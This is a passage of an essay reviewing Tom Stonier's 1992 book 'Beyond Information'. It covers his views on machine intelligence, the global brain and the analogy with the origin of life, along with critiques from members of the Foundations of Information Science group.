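The sixth chapter traces machines from clocks and looms through the calculators of Pascal and Leibniz to electronic computers and robots. An early example is the governor of a steam engine, which has two weights on a spinning shaft. If the engine runs too fast, the weights swing outwards and partly close the steam valve. Like a thermostat, the governor controls one quantity and does nothing else. Calculators likewise can do arithmetic but have no other mental ability, and an entry in Stonier's index describes the computer as an "idiot savant".

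Expert systems extended this to professional judgement. MYCIN, which the book's index lists, was a 1970s program for choosing antibiotics. It had several hundred rules of the form "if these findings are present, then this infection is likely", and asked a doctor questions until it could apply them. Specialists supplied the rules, and the program did not learn from the cases it handled. It is better evidence that people can put some of their knowledge into a machine than that the machine has its own intelligence.

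Neural networks come closer, and Stonier emphasised them in discussing the future of machines. A neural network consists of simple units that send signals through connections of different strengths. During training, a procedure adjusts the strengths whenever the output is wrong, so the network comes to follow rules that nobody wrote down. The book's index includes PAPNET, a neural network system that picked out suspicious cells in cervical smears. Of Stonier's machines, neural networks are the most like his organisms, because they learn and their abilities depend on connections between simple parts. His emphasis on them still looks sound, since today's leading AI systems are neural networks.

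In two headings in the eighth chapter, Stonier forecast that computers would become smarter than people but that human intelligence would stay ahead "for Some Time". In his 1984 essay, he had allowed decades, centuries or even millennia for this, a range so wide that the forecast could hardly fail. In mathematics it took decades. The Decoder (May 2026) reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* that an internal OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a 1946 problem about points in a plane.

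### The merger with machines and the global brain

Stonier expected people and machines to merge. The eighth chapter has sections on the merger of human and machine intelligence and on "alter ego computers", whose index entry includes death and immortality. The 1984 essay describes a milder merger. Stonier thought that children who learned at home with good software and wrote their own programs would differ from other children almost enough to be a new subspecies, *Homo sapiens cerebrus*. He compared them to the early human ancestors who first used weapons, and argued that in higher animals new behaviour, not new anatomy, prepares the way for further evolution. But children do not inherit their parents' programming skills, so the change would be cultural, and "subspecies" is only a figure of speech.

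The largest merger would be the global brain, in which people and computers linked worldwide come to work as one thinking system. Stonier discussed it in chapters five and eight, and the index entries for the first discussion include weather forecasting. Forecasting fits the idea well because stations around the world take measurements and a computer combines them into a prediction that no local observer could make.

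The idea of a global brain was not new, and Heylighen's *Conceptions of a Global Brain* traces three traditions behind it. In the nineteenth century, the philosopher Herbert Spencer described society as an organism whose consciousness is spread through all its members instead of concentrated in a brain. The novelist H. G. Wells wanted a permanent world encyclopaedia, a "world brain" that everyone could consult. The Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin expected human thought to join into a single layer around the Earth, which he called the noosphere. According to its index, Stonier's book mentions Wells and Teilhard in its passages on the global brain, and it ends with a tribute to Teilhard.

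Heylighen mainly objects that the tradition of Teilhard does not explain how or why a new level of organisation would emerge. Some of its supporters pointed out that a brain has about ten billion neurons and that the Earth would soon have about ten billion people. Heylighen calls this a coarse analogy. The neuron figure is also out of date, since neuroscientists now estimate about 86 billion. Even a correct number would prove little, because organs that do not think, such as the liver, also have billions of cells.

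The claim of a shared memory is easier to defend. Heylighen writes that Wikipedia comes close to what Wells wanted but is still far from an active, autonomous brain. Showing that a global brain existed would require finding problems that the whole network solves but no person, company or computer in it solves alone. Weather forecasting only partly qualifies, because particular organisations design and run the system.

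### Machine intelligence and the primordial soup

Stonier's claim that machines begin a new stage of evolution rests on an analogy in the preamble. The first self-replicating molecules appeared in a soup of organic chemicals and led to life. Stonier expected machine intelligence, which has appeared within human society, to lead in the same way to "pure 'Intelligence'", as different from life as life is from other matter. He thought the process was irreversible and would turn humans into something people today would not recognise as human.

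Stonier had become more confident in this comparison since 1984, when he only asked whether machine intelligence might prove as important as those first molecules. The essay ranks the computer with four earlier revolutions. Like the Industrial Revolution, it changes how people produce things, and like the adoption of farming, it changes how they live at home. Like the first use of weapons, it changes what people can do, and like the origin of life, it may start a new kind of evolution. The first three comparisons are about effects on people and need no special theory, but the comparison with the origin of life does need one.

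An analogy between two processes supports a prediction of similar results only to the extent that their causes match. The molecules led to life because they copied themselves from the materials around them, sometimes with errors, and the versions that copied themselves best became more common. The computers of 1984 and 1992 did not reproduce this way, since people designed them, built them and decided which to keep.

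Stonier recognised this gap. He remarked that no steam engine had ever designed another, whereas computers already helped to design their successors, and he asked whether they would eventually replicate without human help. The 1992 book has a section on self-replicating robot factories and the origin of life, and the computer viruses that he counted as truly intelligent could already copy themselves. A factory that built more factories from raw materials would be able to replicate itself, which was the property that mattered in the primordial soup. The analogy would be much stronger if the copies also varied and competed, but in 1992 such a factory was only a proposal.

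Another difference, which no factory would remove, is that a society can regulate, delay or refuse a technology, while the soup could not choose what arose in it. Stonier accepted in 1984 that there was no reason to hurry into the unknown, but he thought it equally mistaken not to move forward.

In a letter of December 1997, Stonier defended reasoning by analogy in general. He wrote that many profound insights came from applying something known in one field to another, and that analogies help to teach unfamiliar ideas. Both points are true, but such an insight still has to be tested in the new field. Machines can surpass people at mathematics without replicating or evolving, so even a correct forecast about their abilities would not confirm the analogy with the origin of life.

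### Progress and stages in evolution

Stonier begins the last chapter, *Summary and Conclusion* (1992), by saying that people have come to accept that the universe evolves and that stars, given the four basic forces of nature, are born, pass through stages and die. The publisher's summary of the book similarly describes intelligence as the "inevitable product of an advanced information system". However, a star's mass largely determines its stages, and astronomers can check the sequence by observing millions of stars of different ages. Biologists know of only one history of life, so they cannot tell how often evolution would produce intelligence if it started again.

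The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould denied that evolution tends towards progress. In 1996 he compared it to a drunkard staggering at random along a pavement, with a wall on one side and a gutter on the other. The drunkard cannot go through the wall, so he eventually falls into the gutter without aiming for it. The wall corresponds to the simplest possible living thing. Life began close to it and could not become much simpler, so random change alone would eventually produce a few organisms that were more complex. Most would stay simple, as bacteria have.

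Peter Corning, a theorist of complex systems, replies that complexity has nonetheless increased overall, and with it the power of organisms to influence their own evolution. The giraffe may be an example. If its ancestors took to eating acacia leaves in dry country, that habit would have favoured individuals with longer necks. The behaviour would have come before the anatomy, without any giraffe inheriting a neck its parents had stretched. Corning admits that nobody can be certain this happened, but the okapi, a short-necked relative that lives in woodland and feeds differently, offers some support for the idea.

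Gould and Corning can both be right about the record. The most complex organisms have become more complex, but this does not require a general tendency toward complexity, since many lineages have become simpler. Tapeworms, for example, have lost their gut. Corning's argument adds that intelligence can promote its own evolution, because an animal that can learn new habits exposes itself to new selection. This applies only to organisms for which learning is an advantage, which excludes many.

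Stonier's stages do not depend on a drive towards progress if they only describe an order, like the hierarchy of information systems in his 1999 letter. The history in Watson and Levin's paper supports such an order. But an earlier stage can be necessary for a later one without leading to it. Most descendants of the early bacteria, for example, are still bacteria.

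## How readers and reviewers responded

No review of *Beyond Information* itself seems to be readily available, so the recorded responses concern Stonier's other books and his theory of information in general. Most come from the Foundations of Information Science group, an international circle of scientists and philosophers that included Stonier. Andrew (2000), in *The Quest for a Unified Theory of Information*, reviewed the proceedings of the group's 1996 conference in Vienna, which end with Stonier's paper on the global brain. According to their introduction, the participants could not decide whether a single theory of information was possible.

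The group also ran a mailing list, where members discussed *Information and Meaning* when it came out in 1997. Allan Combs, a psychologist who was reviewing the book for the journal *World Futures*, invited members to add short commentaries, to which Stonier would reply. Birger Hjørland wanted to take part but could not find a copy in any Danish public library. Brooks (1998) reviewed the book in two pages of *Information Processing & Management*.

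### The exchange with Pedro Marijuán

The fullest discussion was between Stonier and Pedro Marijuán, who, with Gil Maza, had set out the derivation of Stonier's entropy formula a year earlier. Marijuán posted comments on the 1997 book on 3 December, and Stonier answered a week later. Marijuán found it hard to disagree with the aim of connecting physics, chemistry and biology with social life. But the book seemed to him a "rather premature synthetic attempt" that did not always make clear what part intelligence, meaning and consciousness played.

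Stonier replied by quoting Schrödinger, who wrote that knowledge had grown too large for anyone to master more than a small part of it, so some people must attempt a synthesis "at the risk of making fools of ourselves". This is a good reason to try, but it does not excuse unclear concepts. That criticism also applies to the 1992 book, whose criteria for intelligence, for example, do not account for the order in which it ranks its cases.

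Marijuán also doubted that Stonier's figure for converting entropy into bits was new. A paper by Rickey Welch had already given the energy that molecular computing dissipates for each bit, and the value looked the same. Stonier answered that he had reached his figure independently in the late 1980s, though he was embarrassed to have left out Welch's paper, which he had meant to cite. He also thought that his own version expressed the relationship more clearly than the usual formula,

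E = kT ln 2

where E is the energy for one bit, T is the temperature and k is again Boltzmann's constant. Dividing by T and inverting the result gives Stonier's figure, so Marijuán was right. The usual formula is arguably the clearer of the two, because it includes the temperature. It goes back at least to 1961, when the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit must release at least this much heat. None of this affects the 1992 book much, since its account of intelligence does not use the figure.

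The complaint about neuroscience affects the 1992 book more. Marijuán found few references to scientific models of the brain in the 1997 book. Its reference list omitted even Gerald Edelman, whose idea of circuits that pass signals back and forth between brain areas was important to the book. Stonier admitted that his ignorance covered "large areas of well established knowledge". He had picked the models he found convincing, and he expected scientists to understand the brain very well within ten years, which proved far too optimistic. Much of the 1992 book does not need such an understanding, because its definition of intelligence does not mention brains, but its comparison of brains with computers and its forecasts about machines need a sound account of what brains do.

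By 1997 Stonier had also changed his own view of the brain, proposing that it works less like a computer than like a cell that metabolises incoming molecules. He called this process "semantic metabolism". A cell breaks food down and builds its own substance from the parts, and a brain presumably takes a sentence apart and rebuilds it from what the listener already knows. Marijuán found this analogy very rich. It fits the 1992 definition, under which cells and computers are both information-processing systems, but it places brains nearer to cells than to computers. This gives some reason to doubt that one scale can rank a brain against a computer.

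Marijuán's last criticism was that Stonier built his thought on analogies, as popular books do, which might attract a large educated public but could also lower the scientific level. Stonier defended analogy in general and gave two examples from the 1997 book. One compares certain brain processes to a symphony orchestra. The other uses the moving letters of the news sign in Times Square to show how information can create a kind of reality for people watching it. A reader could drop both illustrations without losing the argument. But the forecast in the 1992 preamble rests on the comparison of machine intelligence with the first self-replicating molecules, so the criticism is more serious for *Beyond Information* than for the book Marijuán was discussing.

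The same is true of what Marijuán called "techno-utopian excursions". Stonier replied that they were peripheral to the 1997 book and that he would discuss them in another, *From Ape to Essence*, if he could find a publisher. They are not peripheral to the 1992 book, which has a whole chapter on the future of machines and their merger with people.

### Whether information needs an interpreter

Other writers disagree with the trilogy's starting point, that information exists even if nobody receives it. In ordinary speech, information informs somebody. The economist Fritz Machlup, quoted at length in Capurro and Hjørland's *The Concept of Information*, held that information passes between human minds and that every other use of the word is a metaphor. Capurro and Hjørland take a similar view within their own field, information science, which grew out of library work. They argue that information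 in this field is whatever is informative for a given person. A railway timetable, for example, is informative only for someone who can read it.

Stonier's definition of information as a "capacity to organise" is close to an older meaning of the word. Capurro and Hjørland trace "information" to a Latin verb that meant giving form to something. Virgil used it of thunderbolts hammered into shape, and Varro of a fetus acquiring a head and backbone. Medieval philosophers kept this sense, but it faded in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries as philosophers came to place information in the mind and the senses instead of in the world. Capurro and Hjørland also hold that scientific definitions are neither true nor false, only more or less fruitful for the theories that use them. By that standard, Stonier's definition is good if it helps him explain something.

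Stonier answered the objection by distinguishing information from messages and meaning. On his account, information does not need an interpreter, as meaning does. Capurro and Hjørland report that he compared information to the letters of an alphabet or the chemical units in a strand of DNA. Information may yield a message when something processes it, and the message may acquire a meaning when a recipient processes it. A second, identical strand of DNA carries a redundant message. Repeating a message may add a little to its meaning but does not double it.

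To show that information is a physical quantity, Stonier said that two moles of salt contain twice as much of it as one mole (a mole is a fixed number of particles). This is true of a count of bits, because two moles have twice the entropy of one, but it does not fit his own exponential formula. A second mole squares the number of possible arrangements, so the formula squares the fraction of information that survives, which makes that fraction smaller. The total could double only if I₀, whose value the formula does not specify, grew by an enormous factor.

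Stonier also speculated that information might come in particles, which he called "infons" and compared to photons. In the 1999 letter he said he proposed them to focus attention on the physical reality of information. Infons are therefore a way of presenting the claim that information is physically real, but they are not evidence for it.

DNA is a harder case for Stonier than salt. In most of a human cell, the three-letter sequence UGA marks the end of a protein, but in the mitochondria, which release energy from food, it adds a building block called tryptophan. Stonier could reply that the information is the same and only the message differs. But he defined information as the capacity to organise, and the sequence organises nothing until it is combined with the machinery that reads it.

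This example better suits a middle position, such as that of the physicist Werner Ebeling, a member of the same mailing list. He did not think that information was an artefact of observation or that it existed apart from life. In *FIS discussion*, Ebeling (1998) described it as a relation between two systems and held that it arose in the evolution of life. Two weeks later, in *Biological Information*, Ebeling (1998) asked whether anybody on the list knew of information completely independent of life, and Stonier would have offered the crystal as an example.

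Capurro and Hjørland also report the philosopher Peter Janich's argument that "information" in the natural sciences is only another name for causes. Whether a crystal is a good example depends on this argument. It seems right for salt, because electrical attraction between charged atoms explains why they form a regular lattice, and adding that information organised them explains nothing more. The word is more useful for DNA, because a biologist who knows the code can predict the order of a protein's building blocks from a sequence without following every chemical step.

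Using one word for salt, DNA and conversation raises another problem, which Fleissner and Hofkirchner named "Capurro's trilemma". If "information" means exactly the same thing in every case, it misses what is new about cells and speakers. If the meanings are only similar, someone has to say which one is basic. If they are unrelated, no single theory can cover them all. Stonier never resolved the trilemma, because he wanted one basic property but denied that one definition could fit every system. He also lacked the conversion rates that let physicists treat all forms of energy as one.

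### Søren Brier and the problem of meaning

Søren Brier, another member of the group, had long disagreed with Stonier. In December 1997 he planned to outline the central questions in their disagreement for Combs's collection, and to write a longer review of Stonier's book the following year. After Stonier's death, Brier (1999) wrote in *It is with great regret* that their relationship had been very warm despite their scientific differences, and that he still used Stonier's books.

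Brier (2003), in *The Cybersemiotic Model of Communication*, calls theories like Stonier's "pan-informational" because they treat information as an objective part of all nature. Brier grants that if nature has had an organising power from the beginning, it is easier to understand how matter could organise itself and how cognition could emerge. But he still finds it difficult to see how living things could arise as individuals, or how their use of information differs from a machine's. Such theories also have no account of meaning. For example, a thermostat and a person both respond to a cold room, but the person feels cold and may worry about the heating bill. Stonier can describe both as processing information, but Brier thinks the difference between them is the main thing to explain.

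Brier's alternative, set out in *Information Seen as Part of the Development of Living Intelligence* (2003), divides nature into five levels by the kind of cause at work in each. The lowest is the quantum vacuum, and the second is physical forces. Information belongs to the third level, where chemical patterns fit together as a key fits a lock. Purposes appear only at the fourth level, living things, and conscious purposes at the fifth, people who share a language. In Brier's view, computers and robots handle signals but do not truly deal in signs, partly because they do not maintain, produce or reproduce themselves.

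Brier's approach draws on the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who thought that the basis of nature already contained something like feeling. Brier accepts that this cannot be explained, only inferred as something that knowledge requires. He avoids Stonier's difficulty in getting from information to meaning by assuming a form of mind at the outset, but many scientists would find this assumption harder to accept than Stonier's axiom.

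### Intelligence without the physics

Some later readers associated Stonier mainly with his view of information. In *Tom Stonier*, a 2003 message to a mailing list, Klopper was looking for a lost article and remembered it as mostly about the parallel between information and energy. Ted Goranson, writing to the same list, linked Stonier with the attempt to define information "in the pure", apart from any particular situation. If the theory of intelligence depended on this view, that would be a serious problem for the theory.

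The objections to Stonier's concept of information mostly do not undermine his theory of intelligence. He judges intelligence by what a system achieves, so his criteria apply to a Venus flytrap catching insects whether or not a salt crystal contains information. If Ebeling is right that information began with life, micro-organisms, plants, animals and societies still belong on Stonier's spectrum, and machines can too, because living things build them. Even on Machlup's much stricter view, Stonier could replace "information" with "signals" and keep every observation about bees and plants.

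If crystals and clay did not process information, Stonier would lose the bottom of his spectrum, and the book could not trace one property from matter to mind. The preamble's comparison would also be weaker, because it relies on molecules, organisms and computers having information in common. But Stonier placed crystals and clay under proto-intelligence, so losing them would not change the order of the systems above them.

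The more serious objection to the book concerns machines, and it would stand even if Stonier's physics were correct. Like Stonier, the philosopher Fred Dretske held that information requires no interpretation. But he argued in 1986, as Capurro and Hjørland report, that computers cannot use information because they only manipulate symbols that mean nothing to them. On that view, if intelligence requires meaning, the computers of the time were not intelligent.

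Stonier's criteria do not require meaning, but they include survival and reproduction, which are close to the abilities that Brier says machines lack. An ordinary computer of 1992 did badly on those two counts by both Stonier's and Brier's standards. The two would probably have disagreed about the self-replicating robot factory in Stonier's chapters on machines (6 to 8). If the factory repaired and copied itself, Stonier could easily have called it intelligent, while Brier would have had to accept that signs meant something to it or find another reason to deny that they did.
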